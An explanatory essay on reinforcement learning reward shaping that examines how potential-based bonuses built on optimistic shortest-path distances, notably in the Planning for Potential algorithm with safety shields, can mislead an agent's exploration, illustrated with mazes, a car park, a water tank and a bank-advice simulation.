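# How reward shaping based on optimistic shortest paths can mislead exploration

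## Reward shaping and the risk of guiding a learner too strongly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training, usually for apparent progress, so that the agent learns good behaviour sooner. The designer bases these bonuses on a prior idea of how to solve the task, and that idea may be wrong. Over-biasing means guiding the agent so strongly or so wrongly that it neglects better behaviour for a long time, or permanently.

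### A learner in a small maze

In a simple example, an agent moves through a grid four cells wide and three high, with a wall in place of one inner cell. It starts at the bottom left, and the exit is at the top right. Each cell is a state, and in every state the agent can try four actions: up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so a move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise carries the agent in a random direction. The agent does not know these transition probabilities. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0.

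A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. To compare policies, one computes the return of an episode, which is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, leaving the maze in five steps (the fewest possible) gives a return of about 0.66, and leaving it in thirty steps gives about 0.05. The value V(s) of a state is the average return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. V* and Q* are the same quantities under the best possible policy. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally without a map by taking the action with the highest Q* in each state.

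Q-learning is a standard way to estimate Q* from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. When action a in state s has brought a reward r and a new state s', the agent corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, and the learning rate α, for example 0.1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. The agent commonly follows the ε-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest entry.

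Suppose every entry starts at zero. A step that misses the exit brings no reward and leads to a cell whose entries are also zero, so the update changes nothing and the agent wanders. When the agent first reaches the exit, the entry for its last move rises from 0 to 0.1. On a later visit, the entry for the move before that can rise to 0.009. Nonzero values spread back from the exit by roughly one cell per successful episode.

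This hardly matters in a maze of eleven cells, but it matters more as the distance to the goal grows. In a straight corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random takes n(n + 1) steps on average to reach an exit n steps away, which is 110 steps for a distance of 10 and 10,100 for a distance of 100. Harder layouts take even longer. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, points out that when Q-values start below their true level, the time needed just to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Rewards this sparse are common in practice. In one circuit-design task from *PhysEDA* (2026), the simulator returns no reward until the agent has placed the last of 25 capacitors.

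### Paying for progress

Animal trainers have long rewarded intermediate steps toward a desired behavior. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. A designer can do the same for a machine by adding a shaping reward F to the environment's reward r, so that the agent learns from r + F.

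Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, applied reward shaping to a simulated bicycle. Their agent had to keep its balance while steering to a distant goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle where it was heading for the goal and lost nothing on the way back. The researchers noted that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

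Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the case to a line of four states with a goal at the end. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

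The same trap exists in the maze. Suppose each cell has a potential Φ(s), a number meant to indicate how promising the cell is. A University of Queensland textbook chapter, for a grid of the same shape, uses 1 − d/5, where d is the number of moves to the exit if walls are ignored. A cell on the top row two moves from the exit then has potential 0.6, and its neighbour on the exit side has 0.8. Suppose also that the agent receives a bonus equal to each rise in potential and no penalty for a fall. Leaving slips aside, an agent that paces between these two cells gains 0.2 on every other step, for a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, that is about 1.05, less than the 1.28 it would get by walking out, bonuses included. With γ = 0.99, pacing is worth about 10 and walking out about 1.4, so the same bonus now makes pacing the better choice.

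Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, proved that around any loop on which the potential varies, a bonus for rises alone adds up to half the combined size of the rises and falls, which is always positive. They also trained agents with such a bonus on MiniGrid, a family of grid-world test tasks, and none learned the task in 20 runs.

### The potential-based form

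The remedy that designers still use comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They let the bonus depend on the difference in potential between the state the agent enters and the state it leaves, with the first of the two discounted:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Shaping now penalizes moves to a worse state. The Queensland chapter works through all four moves from the top-row cell with potential 0.6, using γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Moving up or down hits a wall, so the agent stays where it is.

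| Move | Potential of the next cell | Shaping reward | Q after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | +0.12 | +0.012 |
| Up | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.006 |
| Down | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.006 |
| Left | 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.024 |

Before the agent has ever seen the exit, its table already favours the move towards it.

To see what the bonuses do to a whole episode, let the agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

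[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), and these cancel. The second and third do the same with γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. Only the two ends survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions cannot change Φ(s₀), which depends on where the episode began, but γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where and when the episode ended and could still distort the agent's choice. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One gives no reward but has a potential of 1000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped rewards favour the state that gives no reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state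 an episode ends. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

With that rule in place, the discounted shaping rewards of every episode sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. In the maze, an agent that walks straight out from the top-row cell receives +0.12 and then −0.8, since the exit now has potential zero. The discounted sum is 0.12 − 0.72 = −0.6. An agent that first steps forward, back and forward again receives +0.12, −0.26, +0.12 and −0.8, and the discounted sum is again −0.6. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, though people sometimes wrongly conclude from the theorem that they cannot. Looping no longer gives any advantage, because the shaping rewards in the rest of the episode exactly cancel what the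 loop added, so the bicycle would have had no reason to circle.

The shaping rewards add up to the same total for every sequence of states starting from s₀, so their average is also the same, even when actions have random outcomes. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The optimal Q-values with shaping are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Within any one state, this subtracts the same number from every action's value, so the best action remains the best. The policies that are optimal with the shaping reward are therefore exactly those that are optimal without it, a property called policy invariance. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing further about the environment, a bonus of any other form may change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

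The argument holds whether or not Φ is a good potential. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) checked this on a three-state task in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, where a language model supplies the potentials. They tried four sets of potentials, including a deliberately adversarial one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward, and the same policy was optimal each time. But they computed the value of every possible policy instead of training an agent, so the test could not show the harm a bad potential would do during learning.

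### What the theorem leaves open

Bahrpeyma separates two easily confused questions: whether a solution of the shaped task also solves the original, and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. Policy invariance guarantees that the solution carries over, but it does not guarantee that the shaped task is easier, and designers use shaping to make the task easier.

The theorem does not cover which actions the agent tries first. In the table above, the agent has a preference before it has any evidence. In Q-learning, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values, so a misleading potential misguides the agent's early choices.

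Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this does not limit how long learning takes. Q-learning reaches the optimal policy provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, whereas real training stops after a fixed number of steps. Hounwanou and colleagues observe that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and draw exploration away from the productive parts of the environment. Parr tells students that a terrible shaping function can slow convergence and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy has not changed. That is right about where learning ends up if it runs forever, but it understates the risk in a finite run.

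Even a perfect potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* itself as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, which is about as good as a potential based on states can be. The optimal policy was the same in every run, but agents whose Q-values all started at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps, while agents that started at zero converged fast.

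Potential-based shaping can also cause problems while the agent is still training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar placed agents in a grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap, and compared potentials based on straight-line distance with potentials based on the shortest walkable path. Both had the exact potential-based form. The straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in the lava during early training and did not clearly speed up learning, whereas the shortest-path potential made learning faster. Yet on a different map, with a wall in place of the lava and a narrower field of view, some agents with the shortest-path potential fell into loops and never learned the task. The theorem rules out any gain from looping in the long run, but a partly trained agent can still loop.

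In that comparison, the better potential came from a better distance, and the shortest path was a good guide because steps that look possible on the MiniGrid map actually work, which may not be true in other environments. Ng and colleagues seem to have considered this in their test grid, where moves succeeded with probability 0.8. As Klassen recounts, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 so that the potential approximated the expected time to the goal, including failed moves. Because every move in that grid was equally unreliable, the correction scaled all distances equally and could not change which route looked shorter. Accounting for failures would matter a great deal where one route nearly always works and another nearly always fails.

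Designers often leave the correction out because they know which steps are possible but not how likely each one is. They can still compute an optimistic distance, the fewest steps to the goal if every uncertain step turns out in the agent's favour. Planning for Potential, an algorithm from 2022, sets its potentials by the shortest safe path in a model of this kind. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents safe during training, reports signs of trouble in tests of a related approach, with potentials set by shortest-path length in an automaton, a small graph that tracks a safety rule. One learner became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, and another collapsed into the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. The tests do not show whether unlikely steps caused these failures, so they leave open what happens when the bonus rewards progress along a path that exists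 in the designer's model but that the agent rarely completes in the environment.

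## An algorithm that rewards progress along the shortest safe path

Planning for Potential (P4P) is a method for training agents that must obey fixed rules from their first step. *Planning for potential* (2022), by den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, is aimed at regulated fields such as banking and health care. ING Bank funded the study and employed its lead author. Much of the earlier work on safe learning assumed that unsafe behaviour also earns little reward, as when a robot crashes into a wall. Regulation often targets unsafe behaviour that earns more reward. For example, advisers are required to ask about a customer's finances because those who skip the questions may well sell more.

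The best policy within the rules cannot earn more reward than the best policy overall, since the policies that obey the rules are a subset of all policies. Rules can also add required steps before the goal, and the agent must discover each by trial and error. P4P gives the agent a bonus for those steps. A summary on den Hengst's website, *planning for potential*, presents the bonus as a way to offset the difficulty that safety rules add.

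### From a rule to a shield

The paper's running example is a car that has to leave a gated car park. At each step the agent can drive or press a button next to the gate. The state has two labels, one for whether the gate is open and one for whether the car is inside. The safety rule forbids driving until the gate is open.

Den Hengst and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "until". The car-park rule becomes ¬d W o, where d stands for driving and o for an open gate. W is a weak "until", which requires the condition on its left to hold until the one on its right comes true, or forever if it never does.

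A standard procedure turns the formula into a three-state automaton. The automaton starts in q₀, where the agent has not yet acted with the gate open. Pressing the button at a closed gate leaves it in q₀. Any action at an open gate moves it to q₁, where every action is permitted from then on. Driving at a closed gate moves it to an error state.

The method also needs a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. In p₀ the gate is closed and the car is inside, in p₁ the gate is open and the car is inside, and in p₂ the car is out. Pressing the button leads from p₀ to p₁, and driving leads from p₁ to p₂. The model records which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The paper suggests that designers can often build such a model by hand or learn it from data.

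Running the automaton and the model side by side gives a safety game, whose states are pairs such as (p₀, q₀). In each round, the environment picks what the agent observes, then the agent picks an action, and the two choices determine the next state. The agent wins if the game never enters an unsafe state. Driving from (p₀, q₀) leads straight to the error state, so the agent must press the button first to win.

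P4P takes this construction from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018). Their method finds all the game states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. A shield then checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that could take it outside this set.

Their water tank example shows how far ahead a shield has to check for danger. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres might flow in and none out over the next three seconds, however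 rarely that happens. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model. For every action a shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model would make a violation possible after that action, whatever the agent did next.

### From a distance to a bonus

P4P also uses the game to measure progress. The designer describes a goal with the same labels as the rules, which in the car park is simply "not inside". For each safe state g, a search finds the distance Δ(g), the smallest number of transitions that reaches the goal without leaving the safe states. The count includes the action that completes the goal, so a state where the agent can complete it at once has a distance of 1. The potential is the distance saved since the start, multiplied by a positive number c:

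Φ(g) = c (Δ(g₀) − Δ(g))

Here g₀ is the starting state, which always has a potential of zero. In the car park, the calculation gives these values:

| Game state | Situation | Distance to the goal | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p₀, q₀) | Gate closed, car inside | 3 | 0 |
| (p₁, q₀) | Gate has just opened, car inside | 2 | c |
| (p₁, q₁) | Gate open, button pressed again | 2 | c |
| (p₂, q₁) | Car outside | 1 | 2c |

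The shaping reward has the usual potential-based form, γΦ(g') − Φ(g). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, opening the gate earns 0.9 and driving out earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Pressing the button again earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, a small loss for an unnecessary press.

Training then proceeds as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent chooses only among the actions the shield allows and learns from the environment's reward plus the shaping reward. Den Hengst's thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023), gives the full procedure. The listing does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, although Grześ showed that policy invariance can fail without this step. The omission does no harm in the car park, where the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1.46 for the quickest exit and 1.31 for an exit with one needless press, so they favour leaving sooner, as the original reward does. The omission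 could matter in a task where episodes end in game states with different potentials.

### A hostile environment for safety and a helpful one for progress

The shield and the potential come from the same game but treat the environment in opposite ways. An action counts as safe only if the agent can stay safe after every move the environment could make. Distance, by contrast, is the length of a single shortest play. The search in den Hengst's listing takes the minimum over all combinations of observation and action, so the distance is optimistic because the search picks the environment's moves as well as the agent's.

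The water tank shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the goal were to raise the level from 50 to 90 litres. The optimistic distance would be 20 seconds, the time this takes with 2 litres flowing in each second and none flowing out. The model also allows 1 litre to flow in and 1 litre to flow out each second, in which case the level never rises. The shield guards against fast inflow when the tank is nearly full, but the distance calculation would use the same inflow as the normal rate.

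Ignoring probabilities makes sense for safety when even a small chance of a violation is unacceptable, because a shield should then block an action that leads to disaster once in a million times. But in a measure of progress, it means that a step that succeeds once in a million times counts the same as one that always succeeds. If the car-park gate opened on only one press in fifty, the agent would need fifty presses on average, but the distance from the start would still be 3. This could mislead the agent if there were also a longer way out that always worked, but not if the gate were the only way out.

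The theory behind P4P does not settle this problem. Den Hengst and colleagues prove that, under the best safe policy, an action that leads to a shorter distance has a higher Q-value, but only for tasks in which both the rules and the goal refer to the agent's own actions and not to anything it observes. In such tasks the environment cannot hold up progress through the game, so an agent n steps from the goal can get there in exactly n steps, and a reward of 1 is worth more the sooner it comes. They point out that the expected number of steps is unknown without transition probabilities, and they offer the special case as an inspiration for the general algorithm. P4P therefore also uses the optimistic distance in tasks that the theorem does not cover, where it may be far too short.

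### Choosing the size of the bonus

Policy invariance holds for any size of potential, so P4P formally requires only that c is greater than zero. In practice, the size can affect how fast an agent learns, especially when a neural network estimates the Q-values. The P4P paper gives two ways to choose the size.

A designer who can estimate the largest reward in the task can divide that estimate by the distance from the start:

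c = R̂max / Δ(g₀)

If the reward for leaving the car park is 1, then c is 1/3. This keeps the potentials on a similar scale to the real reward, so the bonuses are neither negligible nor overwhelming.

The agent can instead estimate c during training from the negative rewards it receives. One transition in the game may take several steps in the environment. The thesis gives the example of a successful five-step episode with rewards of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 20. The game changes state only twice, after the agent has collected −3 and then after it has collected another 19. P4P stores the negative totals from such transitions, averages them and reverses the sign, so a typical total of −3 gives c = 3. The bonus then roughly cancels the negative reward the agent received while getting closer. In tasks where nearly every reward is zero, the thesis first shifts all rewards so that none is positive, which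 makes the reward for an ordinary step negative.

Estimating c from experience adds some information about unreliable steps, because a transition that takes many attempts has a higher cost. But P4P averages the costs of all transitions into one number, so a single unreliable step raises the bonus for every step on every route and cannot change which route looks shorter. The correction Ng and colleagues made in their test grid had the same limitation. Estimating c during training also makes the potentials change, whereas the original theorem dealt with fixed potentials.

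### Tests in a grid and in a bank

Den Hengst and colleagues first tested P4P in a grid world adapted from Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent had to visit four marked areas in order and received its only reward, of 1, at the end. It could physically enter certain grey cells, but the safety rule prohibited this. They compared five agents: one with neither shield nor bonus, one with a shield only, and three with P4P. Each used tabular Q-learning with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, and trained for 10,000 episodes in each of ten runs with different random seeds.

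The three P4P agents differed in the size of the bonus. From the length of the safe route, the researchers calculated that the average cost of a game transition, c, was about 0.008. One agent estimated c during training, another used c = 0.00001, about 800 times too small, and the last used c = 2, 250 times too large. All three learned much faster than the agents without a bonus, which also eventually reached optimal behaviour. The two agents with fixed but badly wrong values learned even faster than the one that had to estimate c first.

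The paper explains that the scale of the bonus has little effect on a tabular ε-greedy learner. The learner's greedy choice depends only on which action has the highest table entry, and even a tiny bonus can decide that before any real reward arrives. The same reasoning suggests that a small c would not stop a misleading bonus from steering an agent's early choices, although real rewards, once found, would outweigh a small bonus sooner.

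The other test was closer to the intended use. An agent advised a simulated bank customer, aiming to recommend a product and give the right information in as few turns as possible. It received a reward of −1 for each turn and 20 at the end for meeting the customer's information need. The agent had 38 actions, and 136 yes-or-no values described the state. These values had far too many combinations for a table, so the agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values.

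The researchers extracted six rules from a real regulatory document and formalised them with the help of two experts. They ranked the rules by how badly random behaviour did under each one. The table lists the rules from hardest to easiest, with the party whose behaviour lifts each restriction.

| Rule | Who lifts the restriction |
|---|---|
| After a recommendation, explain the expected result until the customer understands it | Customer |
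| After disclosing the customer's profile, make no recommendation until the customer verifies it | Customer |
| Recommend nothing outside the risk profile until the customer confirms the deviation | Customer |
| Make no recommendation until the customer's objective is known | Customer |
| Make no recommendation before disclosing the customer's profile | Agent |
| Make no recommendation before explaining the need for an analysis | Agent |

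The four hardest rules all depend on the customer. The goal for P4P was only to make a recommendation. In the shortest play that reaches this goal, the customer verifies the profile and their objective becomes known. The search treats both as happening at the first opportunity.

Each agent trained on 30,000 dialogues, in five separate runs, and after every 1,000 dialogues the researchers tested it on 500 more. With all six rules in force, the average results were as follows:

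| | No shield, no bonus | No shield, P4P bonus | Shield, no bonus | Shield and P4P bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 5.43 | 6.43 | −11.93 | 5.82 |
| Accuracy | 65.84% | 79.60% | 0.00% | 79.16% |
| Dialogues with a violation | 80.16% | 74.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Turns | 7.73 | 9.49 | 11.93 | 10.01 |

The agent with a shield but no bonus never completed the task. Its average reward of −11.93 consists entirely of the penalty of 1 per turn over an average of 11.93 turns. The shield blocked recommendations until the required steps were complete, but it didn't indicate which steps would help, and the agent didn't learn this through exploration. Adding the bonus raised accuracy to 79.16%, with no violations. The bonus without the shield gave similar accuracy, but 74% of dialogues contained violations.

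The advantage of P4P grew as the researchers added rules. The size of the bonus mattered more here than in the grid. Agents with c = 8 learned faster than agents with c = 1, though both ended at about the same level. These strong results give designers with many rules and few rewards good reason to want a bonus that points in a useful direction.

### The claim about rarely travelled paths

Den Hengst and colleagues give two reasons why P4P avoids over-biasing. First, its bonus is potential-based, so P4P can rely on policy invariance. Second, they acknowledge that the shortest path may be too optimistic a measure of progress if the matching sequences of events are unlikely in the real environment, but they argue that the agent will then observe those sequences infrequently and "the effects of P4P will be limited". They conclude that P4P uses all the symbolic information available "without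 overly biasing the learner".

Policy invariance does not limit how long learning takes, so any protection during training depends on the argument about rarity, for which the paper gives no proof or experiment. That argument would be sound if the agent received its bonus only after completing the whole path, but P4P gives a bonus at every transition in the game. If a path has ten steps, of which the first nine always work and the last works once in a hundred attempts, the agent will rarely complete the path but can collect the bonuses for the first nine steps in every episode.

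The paper's reasoning is much more plausible if the unreliable step comes first, because the agent then seldom gets past the start of the path and so seldom receives the bonuses further on. The claim therefore depends on where the unreliable step is, which you can't tell from the path's overall probability. It also depends on the agent's alternatives, such as a longer route that works more often.

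The experiments do not test the claim either. In the grid world, the abstract model matched the environment exactly, so, as den Hengst and colleagues note, the potentials reflected real progress at every time step. In the bank, the customer could in principle hold up progress along the shortest path, but the researchers did not vary how likely the customer was to cooperate. They changed the size of the bonus by large factors and found P4P robust, but a bonus of the wrong size still rewards movement in the same direction. Their poster about the work lists four open questions, including why some rules make learning so much harder and what happens if the rules change, but none is about the probability of the shortest path.

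### What a shield prevents an agent from discovering

In P4P, the bonus and the shield both narrow what the agent tries. The bonus only makes some actions look better than others, so the agent can still try the rest and, with enough experience, correct a wrong preference. But the shield removes actions altogether, so the agent never sees what a blocked action would have led to and cannot learn that the block was unnecessary. If the designer's model includes a dangerous transition that never occurs in reality, the shield may permanently rule out a harmless shortcut.

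If the model is accurate, this restriction rules out only the behavior the designer wanted to exclude. For environments with known safety dynamics, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that finding the best safe policy amounts to finding the best policy inside its shield. The agent still has to find that policy, and the way it learns from blocked actions can hinder the search. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, an agent moved through a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle. Some versions proposed one action at a time, while others ranked three and let the shield pick the first safe one. Some also received a penalty when the shield overruled them. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path, while the other shielded versions settled on worse ones.

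A shield that ignores probabilities is also stricter than many tasks require. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes blocking an action only if it raises the probability of a violation too far above that of the safest available action. This gives the agent more freedom, but the designer has to know or estimate the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned range of possible probabilities and loosens the restrictions as the estimates improve. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates its shield from new data, but the agent may have to try a blocked action to learn whether it is safe.

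Despite these restrictions, shields often help agents learn faster. In a grid with slippery floors and lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents with a shield reached high rewards early in training. An agent without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into danger. With a shield, an agent spends less time learning to avoid disasters, and fewer of its episodes end early in a crash.

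Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), tested whether a shield could help at the start of training and then be removed. They used six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding moving robots, in which the agent could not see the full state. As in P4P, computing the shield required knowing which transitions were possible but not how likely they were. In the main comparison, agents trained for 5,000 episodes. Some kept the shield throughout, while others lost it after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually, with the shield intervening less and less often. The researchers counted the episodes with a safety violation and averaged the counts over the six tasks.

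| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents that lost the shield suddenly had come to rely on it. They could not violate the rule during the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000, nearly one for every two episodes. They still earned more than agents that had never had a shield, because they had already found the rare rewards. Gradual removal worked much better. The agents were penalized for unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them, and their rewards stayed close to those of agents with a permanent shield. A designer who suspects that a shield is too strict can therefore use it early in training and then let the agent explore what the shield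 had blocked, if a few violations are tolerable.

Carr and colleagues also found limits that help to explain why the shielded agent failed in the bank. A shield does not steer an agent towards reward. In Evade, one of the six tasks, an agent acting at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in only 8% with one. The shield made little difference to learning there, partly because many of the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely. Because a shield ignores probabilities, it blocks useful actions to prevent accidents that hardly ever happen, just as an optimistic distance gives credit for very unlikely successes.

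Carr and colleagues also tried denser rewards to give the agents more guidance. These sped up the first 1,000 episodes but could lower final performance, and they seemed to encourage risky exploration when there was no shield. The researchers next propose giving agents a distance to the target computed from a model, the kind of guidance P4P provides.

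## Other distances to the goal and what they leave out

Designers can measure an agent's distance to its goal in several other ways, most of which leave out probabilities, as P4P's distance does. Some also leave out walls or the effort each step takes. If such a distance ranks two routes in the wrong order, a potential based on it will favour the worse route.

### From straight lines to learned distances

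The simplest choice is the straight-line distance, which needs only the coordinates of the agent and the goal but ignores walls. If a long wall stands between the two, an agent that walks towards the gap at the far end may lose potential with every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this kind of potential in the lava grid where early deaths more than doubled.

The free-space assumption suits an incomplete map. The designer treats every cell as open unless there is evidence of an obstacle, and computes the shortest path as though every move worked. Undiscovered walls and failed moves make the real journey longer than this estimate.

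For larger tasks, a designer can use symbolic planning. STRIPS is a planning notation that describes each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2008) used STRIPS for a maze of 13 by 18 cells, where an agent had to collect six flags from several rooms and carry them to a goal. A MOVE action takes the agent from one area to an adjacent one, and a TAKE action gives the agent a flag that is in the same area. From these descriptions, a planner produced a sequence of 16 actions that collects every flag.

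The potential of a state is the number of plan steps the agent has completed. Taking flag C is the third action, so the potential is 3 just after the agent takes it. Many states never occur in the plan, and giving them all a potential of zero would heavily penalise any departure from it. Grześ and Kudenko let the agent keep the potential of the last plan state it visited, and they store the highest such value for each off-plan state. Leaving the plan then brings only a small penalty, from discounting. However, the potential now depends on the agent's history and can change during training, which the original theorem on policy invariance did not cover.

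A STRIPS plan leaves out how hard each step is to carry out at the low level. Walking the length of a hall and stepping through a doorway each add 1 to the potential, and so would forcing a door that opens on one try in fifty. Grześ and Kudenko point out that most STRIPS planners ignore the cost of actions, so a valid plan may involve far more walking than necessary.

The researchers compared the plan with a potential that covers all 448 abstract states, which they computed by solving a simplified model of the whole maze. This method can handle actions with different costs, but it did worse. The agents learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and only those with the plan in their potential ever collected all six flags. In one run, the agent with the broader potential visited 202 abstract states, while the agent with the plan visited 106. The broader potential rose along many routes,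 so the agent divided its attempts among them and settled on a short route with few flags before it had learned any of the long ones. A potential that rises along a single path concentrates the agent's effort but makes the agent more dependent on that path being good.

Task automata give a coarser measure. An automaton can track which parts of a task the agent has completed, and the designer counts the transitions left before the final state. A reward machine is an automaton that also specifies a reward for each transition. A designer can build a potential from one by calculating the value of each machine state as though the agent could choose any transition and complete it in one step. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and then deliver it for a reward of 1. The state before delivery has value 1, and the state before fetching has value γ. These values don't depend on how far away the coffee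 is or how reliably the coffee machine works.

Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues add spatial detail in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*. Their automata contain conditions on the agent's position, such as both coordinates lying between 7 and 8, and the potential uses these conditions to measure distance. Computing the potential requires only the automaton and the agent's current state, so the designer doesn't have to model the environment. However, the distance ignores any wall or unreliable move that the automaton does not describe.

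An agent can also learn distances from experience. In *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) define the minimum action distance as the smallest number of actions that can take an agent from one state to another, and propose using it for reward shaping. Their method needs only recordings of the states an agent passed through, without actions or rewards. It places states in a space where the distance between two states matches this minimum. Some of their test environments had random outcomes, and there the minimum is the length of the luckiest possible run.

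*State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the same quantity using upper bounds. If a recording shows the agent reaching one state five steps after another, the distance between them is at most five. A single lucky success lowers this bound permanently, however many failures follow. But a success too rare to appear in any recording has no effect, so a learned distance may be less optimistic than one computed from a model.

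| Distance | What the designer needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Coordinates | Walls and failed moves |
| Shortest path under the free-space assumption | A partial map | Undiscovered walls and failed moves |
| Steps in a STRIPS plan | Symbolic descriptions of the actions | The effort and reliability of each action |
| Transitions left in an automaton or reward machine | A formal description of the task | How hard each transition is |
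| Learned minimum action distance | Recordings of visited states | How often attempts fail |
| Shortest safe path (P4P) | Safety rules and a model of possible transitions | Probabilities |

### Optimistic distance and expected time

Suppose a step succeeds with probability p, and a failure leaves the agent where it was. An optimistic distance counts this step as 1, but the average number of tries, E, is larger. The agent always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it then faces the same situation again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

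Helmert and Keller (2019), in *G4. Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning*, a lecture from the University of Basel, give an example with two states next to the goal. The last step always succeeds from the first state, but succeeds with probability 0.01 from the second. The optimistic distance is 1 from both states, even though the expected number of steps to the goal is 1 from the first and 100 from the second.

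Errors of this size can reverse the ranking of two routes. Suppose a short route has three steps, the middle of which works on one try in ten, and a long route has six steps that always work.

| Route | Optimistic distance | Expected time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with one unreliable step | 3 | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Long and reliable | 6 | 6 |

The optimistic distance makes the short route look half as long as the long route, but the short route takes twice as long on average. If the short route has m steps, one of them unreliable, and the long route has n, the long route is faster on average whenever p is below 1/(n − m + 1), which is 1/4 here. Discounting lowers this threshold slightly, because arriving early raises the return more than arriving late by the same number of steps lowers it. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward at the goal, the long route earns more when p is below about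 0.21.

A potential built on the optimistic distance puts the start three steps from the goal and the first cell of the long route five steps away. The shaping reward therefore penalizes the agent for starting along the long route, even though that route is faster.

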